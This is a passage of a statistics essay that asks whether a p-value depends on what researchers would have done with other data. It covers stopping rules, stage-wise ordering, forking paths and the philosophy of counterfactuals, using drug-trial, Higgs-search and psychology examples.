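| 0.05 | 5.7% |
| 0.06 | 5.8% |
| 0.08 | 6.1% |
| 0.10 | 8.3% |
| 0.20 | 19.2% |

The procedure breaks the guarantee at every level up to about 0.058 and keeps it at every level above that. Since a valid p-value must keep it at all levels, Chugg and colleagues are right that this one is invalid. Their conclusion applies to the rule for turning possible data into reports, and with this manager it would be wrong to take it as a warning that 0.10 is too small for what the 50 patients showed.

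The failure still matters to anyone who relies on the whole rule. If companies all have managers like this one, a drug regulator who approves every drug with a reported p-value of 0.05 or less will approve 5.7% of the useless ones. The regulator could get back to 5% by lowering the cutoff to about 0.044, though the drug in this trial would be rejected at either cutoff.

### Why the direction of the extension matters

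The results at 0.05 and 0.10 differ for a reason that applies to any possible extension. Take an observed p-value p from a trial that stopped after a sharp first batch. Then

P(report ≤ p) = p + gains − losses.

The gains are the trials with a first p-value above p that an extension would bring down to p or less. The losses are the trials with a first p-value of p or less that an extension would push above p. The observed p-value overstates the evidence only if the gains exceed the losses.

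At 0.10 there are no gains, because this manager refuses to extend any trial above 0.08, but there are losses of 1.7 points from extended trials whose p-values rise above 0.10. The absence of gains doesn't depend on the exact window. A manager who finds 0.10 too weak to justify more money will presumably find 0.15 too weak as well, and so would extend only trials with better first results than the observed one. Extending those can only remove reports from the range up to 0.10, whatever the researchers would have reported afterwards.

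The possible extension adds some reports of 0.04 or less and removes none. Suppose the first 50 patients in another trial under the same manager give a p-value of 0.04. The researchers stop and announce that the drug works, and nobody ever mentions an extension. If the drug has no effect, the probability of a report of 0.04 or less is still 4.6% rather than 4%, because the manager would have paid to extend some trials that narrowly missed significance. These researchers have more reason to worry about the manager than the researchers in the story do, though they may not know that the manager would have done so.

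A manager with an odder rule for extending the trial could also make the p-value of 0.10 invalid. Suppose the manager considers 0.10 good enough to publish as a trend, and would have paid for an extension only if p₁ were between 0.12 and 0.20. An extension could then bring a p-value down to 0.10 or less, but could never raise one above 0.10. As a result, a useless drug would get a reported p-value of 0.10 or less, whether pooled after an extension or reported without one, in 11.7% of trials. The 50 patients, their data and the decision to stop are the same as before. The validity of the 0.10 therefore depends on which results would have changed the sample size, and not only on whether it could have changed.

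### A valid number for the extended trial

These calculations assume that the researchers would have reported the pooled p-value. Chugg and colleagues make the broader claim that the method fails no matter what number below 1 it gives after an extension. Ignoring the extra patients is a trivial exception to this claim, and a better exception uses their data.

Suppose that the researchers report p₁ if the trial stops at 50 patients. If the manager pays, they analyse the 30 new patients alone, obtain a sharp p-value u from them, and report

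0.05 + 0.03u.

The new patients' results are independent of the first batch, so if the drug is useless, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the report is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.05 and 0.08. That is also how p₁ behaves in the trials that the manager extends. The method takes those 3% of trials out of the window and spreads them evenly over the same window again. Checking each level confirms that the result is valid:

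- For α below 0.05, only trials that stopped can have a report of α or less, and they do so with probability α.
- For α between 0.05 and 0.08, the trials that stopped contribute 0.05. The extended trials contribute 0.03 × (α − 0.05)/0.03 = α − 0.05, so the total is α.
- For α of 0.08 or more, all the extended trials count, just as they would have without an extension, and the total is again α.

The reported number is therefore a valid p-value, and even a sharp one, although it is always below 1. The claim is true in a narrower form. The method fails if an extended trial has any chance of reporting a number below the lowest first p-value that would lead to an extension. If α is just above such a number, then under the null hypothesis the trials that stop without an extension already report a number at or below α with probability α, and the extended trials add to that probability. The pooled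 p-value fails in this way because a good second batch can take it below 0.05.

Like any valid method for this manager's trials, this one cannot help researchers who want an extension to produce a significant result. If the 30 new patients give a u of 0.001, which would be strong evidence by itself, the reported p-value is 0.05003. The method also loses some information because it doesn't use p₁'s position within the window.

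A manager who extended the significant trials too would remove the floor at 0.05. *False discovery rate control in two-stage designs*, a paper on testing many hypotheses at once, describes a procedure of this kind. A hypothesis whose first p-value is above a chosen boundary gets no more data and keeps that p-value. All the others get a second batch of data, and their p-value is the chance, under the null hypothesis, of both getting a first p-value no higher than the boundary and reaching a combined result at least as extreme as the observed one. The paper notes that these p-values are uniformly distributed under the null hypothesis, or in other words, sharp.

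In the drug trial with a boundary of 0.08, this procedure would do better than pooling. For an extended trial with a pooled p-value of 0.05, the researchers could report about 0.031, because trials of useless drugs that would have reached significance at 80 patients after a poor start would now stop at 50. But the researchers could no longer declare success early. Even with a first p-value of 0.01, they would have to enrol the other 30 patients and accept whatever those patients showed.

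### Ranking results from trials of different sizes

Statisticians who design trials with planned interim analyses have dealt with this problem for decades. In a fixed-size trial, the test statistic determines which results count as at least as extreme as the observed one. If a trial can end at 50 or 80 patients, the statistician has to decide whether a given result at 50 is more or less extreme than one at 80.

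*What inference for two-stage phase II trials?* considers a design that treats 24 patients and continues only if at least 8 respond, in which case it treats another 39. One trial stops with 7 responders out of 24 (29.2%). Another continues and ends with 18 out of 63 (28.6%). The first trial has a slightly higher response rate, but the second passed the test at 24 patients that the first failed. Either trial could defensibly be ranked higher, and the two rankings lead to different p-values. The paper also criticises the common practice of calculating the final p-value as if the sample size had been fixed at 63, because this calculation includes impossible outcomes in which the trial continued despite having too few early responders.

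*Stage-wise ordering* ranks trial results first by the stage at which the trial ended. A trial that stops early for success ranks above every trial that continues, and trials that end at the same stage are ranked by their test statistics. Grayling, Robertson and colleagues (2018), in *Design optimisation and post-trial analysis in group sequential stepped-wedge cluster randomised trials*, trace the idea to a 1957 paper by Armitage. According to *Sequential nonparametrics and semiparametrics* (2008), David Siegmund used an ordering of the possible results to construct exact confidence intervals after repeated significance tests, and Tsiatis, Rosner and Mehta extended the method to the standard trial designs of Pocock and of O'Brien and Fleming.

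Grayling and Wason (2022), in *Point estimation following a two-stage group sequential trial*, work out the ordering for a trial that continues only if z₁ lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. That is the shape of the manager's rule, with l = 1.405 and u = 1.645. First-stage results at or above u rank highest. All the second-stage results come next, in order of their pooled z, and first-stage results below l rank lowest. The p-values are then

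- after stopping at the first stage: P(Z₁ ≥ z₁), the ordinary p-value;
- after going on: P(Z₁ ≥ u) + P(l < Z₁ < u and pooled Z ≥ pooled z).

The withdrawn extension falls under the first formula. The trial stopped with a z₁ of 1.28, which is below l, and its stage-wise p-value is 0.10. Every extended trial ranks above it, but all of those also had a higher z₁, so the set of results at least as extreme is the same as it would be if the manager could not have extended the trial.

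For extended trials, the formula gives values between 0.05 and 0.08. A pooled p-value of 0.05 becomes 0.057, by the same sum that gave the failed error rate, and a pooled p-value of 0.01 becomes 0.051. This is similar to reporting 0.05 + 0.03u, except that where the stage-wise p-value falls between 0.05 and 0.08 depends on the data from all 80 patients.

The validity of the p-value rule therefore depends on two counterfactuals. The rule is invalid if the manager would have paid for an extension after a better result and the researchers would then have reported a number that could fall too low, such as the pooled p-value, but it is valid if they would have reported the stage-wise p-value. Chugg and colleagues describe their researchers as people who know their statistics, so they might well have calculated a stage-wise p-value after an extension, in which case they can validly report 0.10.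 But they could only have calculated it if they knew the limits of the manager's window, and it is doubtful that even the manager knew them.

Stage-wise ordering also has odd consequences. Suppose the manager extends a trial, the new patients do badly, and the pooled p-value is 0.40. The stage-wise p-value is 0.078, so the extended trial counts as stronger evidence than the trial that stopped at 0.10, although most readers would consider it weaker.

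Other orderings avoid this. Grayling and Wason list several, including ones based on the estimated effect and on the likelihood ratio, and say that no single ordering is the most logical. For the manager's test, ordering by likelihood ratio means ranking results by z, regardless of trial size. The p-value for the trial that stopped at 0.10 is then 0.083, the same sum as before. If one ranks results by the average difference in blood pressure, it is 0.077. With the same 50 patients and the same manager, a valid p-value can therefore be 0.10, 0.083 or 0.077, depending on how one would have ranked trials that never took place. Under two of the three orderings, the withdrawn offer makes the evidence look slightly stronger.

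This fits what statisticians have found with planned interim analyses, where ignoring the stopping rule can cause errors in either direction. In simulations by Grayling and colleagues, 95% confidence intervals that ignored the interim looks contained the true effect in less than 92% of trials in some settings and in nearly 98% in others. Intervals based on stage-wise ordering stayed close to 95%.

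### A search for the Higgs boson

The manager would have continued only if the result had been better than the observed one. In an example from particle physics, a worse result could have led to an extension. Demortier, who credits the example to James Berger and Donald Berry, describes a physicist who searches accelerator data for the Higgs boson. Known processes should produce 50 events that look like the particle, and the physicist counts 68. If there is no new particle, the chance of 68 or more is 0.89%, so the physicist claims significance at the 1% level.

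But what would the physicist have done with a count that was not significant? Perhaps taken another sample of the same size and tested the two together. With 100 background events expected in total, the combined count would be significant at 1% from 125 upwards. The physicist's real procedure is then to reject the background-only hypothesis if the first count is at least 68, or, failing that, if the total is at least 125. Its error rate is

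0.89% + 0.63% = 1.52%.

Demortier calculates that the physicist must use a cutoff of 0.67% at each test to bring the rate down to 1%. This requires at least 69 events in the first sample or at least 127 in the two samples combined. The physicist observed only 68 in the first sample, so Demortier concludes that the physicist should not have rejected the hypothesis.

Here the extension that never took place does make the observed p-value invalid. The physicist would have extended only searches with a worse first result, so extensions could add reports of 0.89% or less but could not remove any. Under the null hypothesis, the probability of such a report is therefore more than 0.89%.

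Demortier then supposes that the physicist takes the second sample after all. If it contains 57 events, the total is 125 and the p-value is 0.88%, which is not below 0.67%. A colleague who had the same 125 events but had not looked at the data halfway could have claimed significance at 1%. If the second sample contains 59 events, the total is 127, the p-value is 0.52% and the result is significant, "unless of course the physicist was planning to take a third sample".

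Demortier's verdict on the 68 events also depends on what the physicist would have reported after a second sample. The figure of 0.67% comes from using the same cutoff at both tests. A physicist could instead count 68 events in the first sample as significant and otherwise require 131 events in both samples together. The second test then adds only 0.09 percentage points to the error rate, bringing it to 0.98%. Under that plan, 68 events are significant at the 1% level, even though the physicist would still have taken a second sample after a lower count.

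Stage-wise ordering leads to the plan with 131 events. A search that stops at 68 keeps its p-value of 0.89%, and the whole penalty for the extra test applies to the second sample. *Error statistics doesn't blame for possible future crimes of QRPs (ii)* (2025), a blog post that defends error rates, similarly says that the significance level includes only the chances to reject "up to the point it stops".

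But the physicist can't adopt this plan after counting 68 events. Someone who picks 131 because it makes 68 significant, and would have picked 127 if the first count had been 69, has a procedure with three ways to succeed. Demortier's rule that the calculation must include every choice the experimenter makes would cover this choice too. The claim of significance at 1% is valid only if the physicist would have required 131 events from the second sample, which was never taken.

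### Bob's coin tosses

Counterfactual stopping can also make a p-value invalid by an amount too small to matter. Consider Bob, a data scientist at an IT company, who tests whether customers prefer one of two designs. The null hypothesis is that each customer chooses as if by tossing a fair coin. Bob collects 10,000 choices, as planned, and obtains a p-value of 0.04. His boss, Alice, learns that he looked at the data once, after 5,000 choices. She asks what he would have done if more than 4,800 of those 5,000 had gone the same way, say tails. Bob says he would of course have stopped. Alice tells him his p-value is wrong because it assumes the sample size would have been 10,000 whatever the data showed.

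Alice has a point by the strict definition, but the possible early stop has a tiny effect on the error rate. A fair coin gives about 2,500 tails in 5,000 tosses, with a standard deviation of about 35, so a count of 4,800 is 65 standard deviations above the average. The probability of reaching it is less than 1 in 10¹¹⁴⁰, and the possible early stop can't change the error rate by more than that. Allowing for an equally lopsided count of heads would only double this limit.

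Even this exaggerates the effect. Stopping early creates a new false rejection only if the full 10,000 tosses would not have led to rejection. After 4,800 tails in the first half, the second half would have to be almost all heads to balance this, so Bob would almost always have stopped an experiment that was going to reject fairness anyway. Rounding the p-value to 0.04 introduces a far larger error than his hypothetical decision.

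Suppose that Bob had planned only 5,000 choices and obtained a two-sided p-value of 0.04. Alice could then have asked a better question, which is whether he would have collected more if the p-value had been 0.055. Results from a fair coin come that close to significance often enough that a yes has a measurable effect. If Bob would have collected another 5,000 choices after any p-value between 0.05 and 0.06 and pooled the results, his error rate at the 5% level is about 5.2%, and the probability that he reports a p-value of 0.04 or less is about 4.2%. If he would have done so after any p-value between 0.05 and 0.10, the figures are 5.8% and 4.7%. Those corrections would be worth making, but to choose between them Bob has to say how large a p-value would still have led him to collect more.

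## Should a result be judged by what its authors might have done?

Alice could correct Bob's p-value only by asking about results he never got. Some statisticians think a method that requires such questions is flawed. Berger and Wolpert (1988) make this case in *The Likelihood Principle* with a story about a scientist who answers such questions honestly. Demortier adapts the story to a search for the Higgs boson.

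The scientist has 100 observations with a known standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0.2, and wants to test whether the true average is zero. This gives z = 2 and a two-sided p-value of 0.046. A careful statistician asks what the scientist would have done if the result had not been significant, and the scientist says, "Collected another 100 observations." As in the Higgs search, the second chance to reject requires a stricter cutoff, here 2.18 instead of 1.96, so the result is not significant and the scientist has to collect the second batch.

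Suppose the pooled z for all 200 observations is 2.2, which passes the cutoff. The statistician again asks what would have happened if it had not. The scientist is waiting to hear about a grant renewal, which would have paid for a third batch. The statistician replies that the verdict must wait for the funder's decision. If the funder refuses, 2.2 is significant. If the funder pays, the scientist has three chances to reject, the cutoff rises to 2.29, and the scientist must collect another 100 observations. The scientist asks the funder to refuse and decides not to answer such questions again.

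Berger and Wolpert don't fault the statistician, because they think anyone who uses frequentist measures must allow for the scientist's stopping rule, even one that the scientist only had in mind. They object to the frequentist premise that leads to this requirement. They accept the likelihood principle, which makes the scientist's plans irrelevant to what the data show.

A frequentist has more options than the story includes, however. If the funder decides without seeing the data, the statistician can treat the grant as a coin toss and average the error rate over both outcomes. With a cutoff of 2.18 at every look, the error rate is 5% without the grant and about 6.5% with it, so at even odds the average is about 5.8%. Alternatively, the scientist can commit in advance to using a cutoff of 2.18 at the first two looks and claiming nothing from a third. A z of 2.2 is then significant immediately,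 whether or not the funder awards the grant. The grant affects whether the result is significant only if the scientist would have used the third batch as another chance to reject the null hypothesis.

### An honest p-value of 0.02

The philosopher Deborah Mayo, who defends the use of error rates, calls the grant argument "crazy" in *Error statistics doesn’t blame for possible future crimes of QRPs (ii)*. Mayo takes Berger and Wolpert to mean that calculating the p-value requires the probability of winning the grant. Their statistician actually waits for the outcome and never assigns it a probability, but Mayo's main objection does not depend on that reading.

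Mayo imagines a trial with a planned sample of 100 and a p-value of 0.02. A critic points out that after a disappointing result, the researcher might have kept sampling until the p-value reached 0.05 and then hidden the search. Such a search always succeeds eventually, so on the critic's view the honestly obtained 0.02 would have to "balloon to 1". Mayo thinks it remains 0.02. If the researcher admits to the temptation, others have a reason to audit that researcher more strictly in future, but the admission doesn't change what this result supports. Otherwise, Mayo argues, it is hard to see how anyone could obtain a valid p-value, because any researcher might have searched through subgroups after a failed trial.

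The critic's figure of 1 is wrong even if the researcher would certainly have cheated. Someone who adds one observation at a time and stops on reaching 0.05 will almost always end up with a p-value just below 0.05. This researcher is certain to report 0.05 or less, but if the treatment is useless, will report 0.02 or less only about 2% of the time. A researcher who would instead add a single batch of 100 and report the pooled p-value would report 0.02 or less in 3.1% of such trials. Mayo is therefore right that 0.02 does not balloon, but a realistic habit of cheating could still make it too small by about a third. The critic would have a much better case if the first researcher had obtained 0.049.

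A commenter on the post, "fwiw", objected that Mayo also relies on an assumption about what the researcher would have done. Berger and Wolpert assume that sampling continues if there is no effect to report and the grant comes through, while Mayo assumes it stops at 100 whatever happens. "If we don't agree on this, we won't agree on the p-value", the commenter wrote. Mayo did not see the point of the question. Another commenter, John Byrd, answered that talk of intentions is misleading and that the focus should be on "the design protocol as actually done".

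Byrd's answer still depends on a counterfactual. The researcher collected 100 observations and stopped, which fits both a plan to stop at 100 and a plan to stop only if the result was significant. To choose between them, Byrd needs to know what the protocol would have required if the results had been different. A written protocol can supply this information. Mayo's example includes one, or at least a sample size fixed in advance, but Berger and Wolpert's scientist had only "decided to take a batch".

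### One analysis among many

The same dispute arises when the amount of data is fixed but different data would have led to a different analysis. Berger and Wolpert describe a trial with two treatments and a control group. The first treatment was not significantly better than the control at the 0.1 level. The experimenter then added the patients on the second treatment to the control group, explaining that nobody had expected that treatment to work, and the first treatment became significantly better at the 0.02 level. The second test is legitimate if the experimenter had always intended to combine the groups, and Berger and Wolpert find it disconcerting that a frequentist has to know what the experimenter intended. They admit that a Bayesian may also care what the experimenter was thinking, but only as a guide to how plausible the hypothesis was beforehand.

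Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, accept the same dependence and use it to criticise published studies. They distinguish four ways to arrive at a test:

1. Only one test is possible, and the researcher performs it.
2. The researcher picks one of several possible tests before seeing the data.
3. The researcher performs one test, but would have performed a different one if the data had been different.
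4. The researcher performs several tests and reports the best.

They think many researchers run a single analysis but would have run a different one if the data had been different. When critics say so, they think, the researchers hear an accusation of running many analyses and reporting the best result. They write the single, data-dependent analysis as T(y; φ(y)), where y is the data, T is the test statistic and φ is the set of choices such as whom to exclude and what to compare. Because φ depends on y, the analysis varies over the hypothetical repetitions of the study that define the p-value.

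A single test chosen after seeing the data can be as misleading as a search through several tests. Suppose a researcher checks whether men or women show the larger difference, in standard errors, and tests only that sex, with a two-sided test at the 5% level. If there is no effect in either sex, the test rejects when the larger of two independent z values, in absolute value, exceeds 1.96, which happens 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of the time. A researcher who tests both sexes and reports the better result has the same error rate. If the first researcher would have tested men whatever the data looked like, the rate is 5%, although the data, the test and the published article could be identical. Gelman writes in *Forking paths come from choices in data processing* (2018) that someone who did only one comparison still has the problem if the data influenced which comparison it was.

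Gelman and Loken acknowledge that it might seem unfair to criticise a study for what its authors would have done with other data. But they say that people who accept p-values "have to respect the legitimacy of modeling what would have been done". They discuss several psychology papers on this basis.

Alec Beall and Jessica Tracy reported that women at peak fertility were three times more likely than other women to wear red or pink. Gelman and Loken argue that a pattern in red alone or pink alone would also have fitted the theory, as would an effect in only one of the two samples. Beall and Tracy counted days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle as peak fertility and compared them with all other days, while a study of fertility and voting in the same journal that year compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25. Tracy and Beall answered that they had set out to test one specific hypothesis from their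 earlier work. Gelman and Loken believe them, but say that one scientific hypothesis can correspond to many statistical ones.

Daryl Bem's subjects guessed the future position of erotic pictures correctly 53.1% of the time (p = 0.01) but did no better than chance with other pictures. Bem and two colleagues insisted that previous experiments had led them to predict an effect for erotic pictures specifically. Gelman and Loken similarly reply that the theory could also have explained a significantly worse result with erotic pictures, because arousal might interfere with precognition.

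The critics' evidence about what these researchers would have done is mostly indirect. Two teams used different days, so the field has no fixed rule, but each team may always use the same days regardless of its data. The critics have stronger evidence about a paper on men's arm circumference and their views on redistributing wealth. Its supplement reports that the key result was not significant in the American sample with the original attitude scale, and became significant after the researchers dropped two items that were unreliable in that sample. They may have had good reasons for dropping the items, but the supplement documents that their choice depended on the data.

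Gelman and Loken expect researchers to respond in one of three ways. Some may concede the point. Others may insist that they would have done the same analysis on any data, which Gelman and Loken find implausible when nobody registered a plan. Still others may say that the analysis would of course have been different with different data, because a paper should report what its authors found. Gelman and Loken have some sympathy with this last answer, but say that anyone who gives it must stop claiming that chance alone would produce such a result less than 5% of the time.

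### A defence of the test that was reported

Not every fork raises the error rate. The psychologist Mark Rubin calls a fork *result-neutral* if it follows a general rule, such as transforming scores when they are too skewed, instead of a search for significance. In *An Evaluation of Four Solutions to the Forking Paths Problem*, Rubin (2017) nevertheless calculates that three such decisions, with eight possible paths, raise the error rate from 5% to 33.66%. That figure is 1 − 0.95⁸, the chance that at least one of eight independent tests is significant. It would be correct for a researcher who always found a significant path if one existed. But if each path has a 5% error rate among the samples that lead to it, the overall rate is an average of eight rates of 5%, which is also 5%. As with the manager's extensions, the harm depends on whether the choices favour significant results.

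Rubin prefers remedies such as giving up long-run error rates and reading p-values as Fisher did, as a measure of how well the present data fit the null hypothesis. On this reading, a researcher has to consider the tests that were performed but not those that might have been. Rubin (2026), in *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach*, goes further and argues that even unreported tests don't affect the error rate of the reported one. In the paper's example, a researcher compares the self-esteem of men and women and gets p = 0.061. The researcher removes an outlier, gets p = 0.032, and reports only the second result. Someone who counts both tests would put the error rate at up to 9.8%. Rubin says this figure applies to a different claim, that at least one of the two null hypotheses is false. The researcher claimed only that the second is false, and a test of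 the second alone has an error rate of 5%.

Rubin compares saying that the first test inflates the error rate of the second to saying that a person's height has been inflated because a friend is taller. Mayo had argued that when a "hunting expedition" often finds something by chance, there is little assurance that this particular finding is not a mistake. Rubin answers with the example of 20 athletes who take a drug test. If an official looks through the results and announces only the positive one, the test is no less reliable for the athlete who failed it.

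This is correct for the athlete, whose chance of a false positive was 5% however many others took the test. But if all 20 are clean, the official has a 64% chance of having someone to accuse. People who hear only the announcements need to know how often the official makes a false one, and they can't learn that from the reliability of a single test. The comparison also fits less well when a drug trial might be extended, because there is only one drug. If the manager extends near misses and the researchers report pooled p-values, the regulator will still approve 5.7% of useless drugs. Rubin grants that hiding null results can bias the broader conclusions people draw from a study, but does not count this as a type I error.

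Rubin's better argument against the error rate of the "actual" procedure is that often nobody can calculate it. The researcher who removed an outlier succeeded at the second attempt, but with another sample might have gone on to add covariates or switch outcomes, and stopped after the fifth attempt or the twentieth. The formula requires the number of tests in every possible repetition, and a full record of this study would give that number for only one.

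### Conditioning on what the analyst saw

Frequentists can keep an error guarantee without considering every fork if they calculate it over a narrower set of repetitions. Demortier adapts a well-known example by David Cox to particle physics. A physicist measures the mass of a rare particle, which is equally likely to decay in either of two ways. One kind of decay gives a measurement with a standard error of 1, and the other gives one with a standard error of 10. The physicist wants an interval that contains the true mass 68% of the time. If that rate only has to hold over both kinds of decay together, the intervals with the shortest average length are ±2.20 after a precise measurement and ±5.06 after an imprecise one. But these contain the true mass in 97% of precise measurements and only 39% of imprecise ones. Demortier says a physicist who has made an imprecise measurement should report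 ±10, because the other kind of decay, which might have happened but didn't, is irrelevant to this measurement.

Bi, Markovic and colleagues (2017), in *Inferactive data analysis*, apply this reasoning to analysts who explore their data before choosing a test. Write T for the data and Q(T) for the answer to some question that the analyst asks of them, such as which variables look important. After seeing that the answer is q, the analyst may choose any test statistic S, but must calculate the p-value from only those data sets that would have given the same answer:

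p = P(S(T′) ≥ S(T), given that Q(T′) = q),

where T′ is a random data set under the null hypothesis. Among samples that give the answer q, this p-value is at or below 0.05 at most 5% of the time.

If the researcher who tested whichever sex showed the larger difference found it in men, with an ordinary p-value of p, the conditional p-value is 1 − (1 − p)², so 0.03 becomes 0.059. The method's great advantage is that the researcher doesn't need to say what would have happened if women had shown the larger difference. Bi and colleagues say that this allows an analyst to ignore the forking paths, and that ordinary science already does so. When researchers explore one data set and test the resulting idea on a new one, nobody asks what they would have tested if the first data set had looked different.

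Conditioning loses information. A researcher who looked at both sexes but would have tested men anyway must also report 0.059 to have the conditional guarantee, although 0.03 was valid. The more questions an analyst asks of the data, the less information remains for the test, and the analyst must declare every question. Bi and colleagues compare an expert who uses a few standard methods on data about drug resistance in HIV with a student who tries everything taught in class. They expect the expert to have the more powerful test, even if both choose the same mutations.

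Conditioning on the decision can raise the p-value greatly when the decision was whether to stop. Berger and Wolpert's scientist, with a p-value of 0.046, would have stopped only for a p-value of 0.05 or less. Conditioning on stopping divides the p-value by 0.05, which raises it to 0.91. In the withdrawn extension, where the manager would have paid for p-values between 0.05 and 0.08, the trial stops 97% of the time under the null hypothesis. The conditional p-value is then 0.07/0.97 = 0.072, a little below the reported 0.10. Both calculations require knowing which other results would have led to the same decision. In the comparison of men and women, that follows from the question the researcher asked. In the trial, it depends on what the manager would have thought of a p-value of 0.07. If the analyst saw the exact p-value before choosing what to do, conditioning on everything the analyst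 saw fixes the p-value, so no test is possible.

### Whose error rate?

Demortier's rule is that the imaginary repetitions must include every element of chance and choice, including when experimenters stop and what they do afterward. This doesn't settle the dispute, because Demortier also accepts Cox's reasoning. An analyst may therefore identify an element of chance and hold it fixed instead of averaging over it, as long as the analyst decided how to divide up the possible results before seeing the data. Bi and colleagues are more permissive, since they let analysts think of a new question after seeing the answer to the last one. The rule also leaves open who repeats the experiment. It could be people who follow the written protocol, this researcher with this researcher's habits, or everyone in the field who publishes results of the same kind.

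Mayo's p-value of 0.02 is correct for the protocol. It assumes that the researchers follow the protocol, so if that specifies 100 observations, a temptation to continue doesn't change the p-value. The grant matters only if the protocol mentions it. Berger and Wolpert's argument still holds against studies without a protocol, and so does Gelman and Loken's, since neither of the fertility studies had registered its analysis in advance. Rubin in effect writes a protocol afterwards, based on the test in the published report. The resulting p-value correctly measures how well the data fit the hypothesis under that test's model, but it is an error rate only for a researcher who would have reported that test whatever the data showed.

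If the relevant error rate is the one the researcher's habits produce, Mayo can no longer separate the audit from the p-value. A researcher who routinely adds a second batch after a disappointing first one will report a p-value of 0.02 or less for 3.1% of useless treatments, whatever the protocol said. On this reading, the commenter was right that people with different beliefs about those habits will disagree about the p-value. Gelman and Loken's argument is also strongest on this reading, provided that they are right about what the researchers would have done. Demortier's wording supports the reading too, since the repetitions are supposed to represent the actual experiment.

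Readers of a journal usually know neither the researchers' protocols nor their habits. Suppose that half of the researchers in a field stop at 100 observations as planned, and the other half add another 100 whenever the first result is not significant. Studies of a useless treatment will then report a p-value of 0.02 or less about 2.5% of the time, and a reader who cannot tell the two groups apart should use that figure. This is unfair to the researchers who stop as planned, whose own rate is 2%. If the auditing that Mayo recommends identifies them, the reader can use 2% for their results, even if the audit doesn't change the researcher's p-value. Gelman and Loken's observation that two teams used different days is direct evidence about the habits of the field as a whole, so they no longer need to guess what either team would have done.

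In the case of the withdrawn extension, whether the p-value of 0.10 is valid also depends on which procedure's error rate is meant. Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald treat the manager's willingness to pay as part of the procedure, which makes the p-value invalid. The trial's own plan was to enrol 50 patients and analyse them. Someone who wants the error rate of that plan can accept all the arithmetic and still call the p-value valid.

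## Is there a fact about what researchers would have done?

In most of the examples so far, a stated rule determined when researchers would have collected more data. For example, a manager would pay for more data whenever the first p-value was between 0.05 and 0.08. Real researchers may have no such rule, or may not know what theirs is.

Critics of p-values illustrate this with a fictional psychologist called Amy. She tests whether people respond to a word at a different speed after seeing an emotional word, such as "cancer" or "love", than after a neutral one, such as "poster" or "rice". With 20 subjects she gets p = 0.045 and prepares to submit a paper. Then a colleague asks what she would have done if the result had not been significant. The table lists six answers she might give and, for each, how often she would report a p-value of 0.045 or less if emotional words made no difference.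 The figures are for a two-sided test on normal data with a known spread, and assume that if she had extended the experiment, she would have pooled the old and new data.

| Amy's answer | Chance of a report of 0.045 or less |
|---|---|
| "I don't know." | no single figure |
| "I can't remember, but we discussed it at a lab meeting last week." | depends on what the lab agreed |
| "I would have stopped anyway." | 4.5% |
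| "I would have tested 20 more people and then stopped for certain." | 7.4% |
| "I would have tested about 10 more if p was below 0.25, and otherwise stopped." | 6.4% |
| "I would have tested 20 more, but only if a journal accepts my other paper, because otherwise I won't have time." | 4.5% or 7.4%, depending on the journal |

The critics conclude that the p-value is undefined if Amy doesn't know what she would have done, depends on a letter not yet written if she is waiting for the journal, and is unaffected only if she would have stopped anyway. They are right if she would have pooled the data. If she would have used stage-wise ordering, she could not have reported a p-value below 0.05 after extending the study, so her 0.045 would stand whichever answer she gave. The colleague should therefore also have asked what she would have reported.

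Some of the answers cause little trouble. The journal's decision has nothing to do with Amy's reaction times, so a statistician can treat it as a coin toss, like the grant in Berger and Wolpert's story. If acceptance is as likely as rejection, the figure is 6.0%. The vagueness of "about 10" matters little, because testing 8 or 12 people instead would change the 6.4% by only about a tenth of a percentage point. And if the lab agreed on a rule that Amy has forgotten, the rule is still the same, and a colleague may remember it.

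"I don't know" is harder to deal with. Amy may never have thought about what she would have done, or she may have thought about it and still be unable to predict it. In either case, there may be no stopping rule to recover.

### Plans, dispositions and counterfactuals

In her answers, Amy conflates three things that can differ from one another. A *recorded plan* is what the researchers committed to in a protocol or the minutes of a lab meeting. A *disposition* is how they tend to act when they get a certain kind of result, and it may be probabilistic. A *counterfactual* is a statement about one occasion, such as "if Amy's p-value had been 0.06, she would have tested 20 more people".

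Suppose a company's protocol says that a trial ends at 50 patients, but the manager has paid to extend four of the last ten trials that narrowly missed significance. The protocol establishes the plan, and the track record is evidence that the manager is disposed to extend such trials about 40% of the time. Neither establishes what the manager would have done about this trial if its p-value had been 0.07.

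The word "counterfactual" is slightly misleading here because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers also use it for sentences of the form "if A were so, C would be so" when A turns out to be true. A sampling plan implies one sentence of this form for every possible result, and running the study tests only one of them. The withdrawn extension confirms what the manager would do at 0.10 but doesn't test the sentences about 0.06 and 0.07.

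Chugg and colleagues find it disturbing that a p-value depends on such sentences, because what would have happened is "often quite unknowable (or even meaningless to speak about)". Calling the manager's decision at 0.07 unknowable implies that there is a right answer nobody can find, whereas calling it meaningless to speak about implies that there is no right answer.

Hájek's *Most Counterfactuals are False* quotes two stories by the philosopher Robert Stalnaker that show the difference. In the first, Tweedledee and Tweedledum toss a fair coin, and someone runs off with it before they can see how it landed. Tweedledee is sure it was heads and Tweedledum is sure it was tails. Neither has grounds for this, but one of them is right. In the second, the thief takes the coin before the toss, and they argue about how it would have landed. Stalnaker says that neither claim is true unless some fact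 makes one of them true. The manager's decision at 0.07 resembles the second story, except that people's decisions are often more predictable than coin tosses.

### Can such statements be true?

Stalnaker and David Lewis developed the best-known account of counterfactuals. Roughly, "if A were so, C would be so" is true when C holds in the possible worlds most similar to ours in which A holds. They disagreed about whether worlds can tie for most similar, and Stalnaker's theory allows only one most similar world. C either holds or fails to hold in that world, so either "if A were so, C would be so" or "if A were so, C would not be so" must be true. This principle is called *conditional excluded middle*.

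Lewis rejected it, using an example from Quine that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Counterfactuals* discusses. Bizet was French and Verdi was Italian. If they had been compatriots, both could have been French or both Italian, and neither possibility seems closer to the facts. In a passage that the philosopher Hannikainen quotes, Lewis therefore denied both that Bizet would have been Italian if they had been compatriots and that he would not have been.

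Suppose the manager could have made either decision at 0.07. On Stalnaker's view, either the manager would have paid or the manager would have refused, though there may be no fact that settles which. On Lewis's view, if the closest possibilities include both decisions, "would have paid" and "would have refused" are both false.

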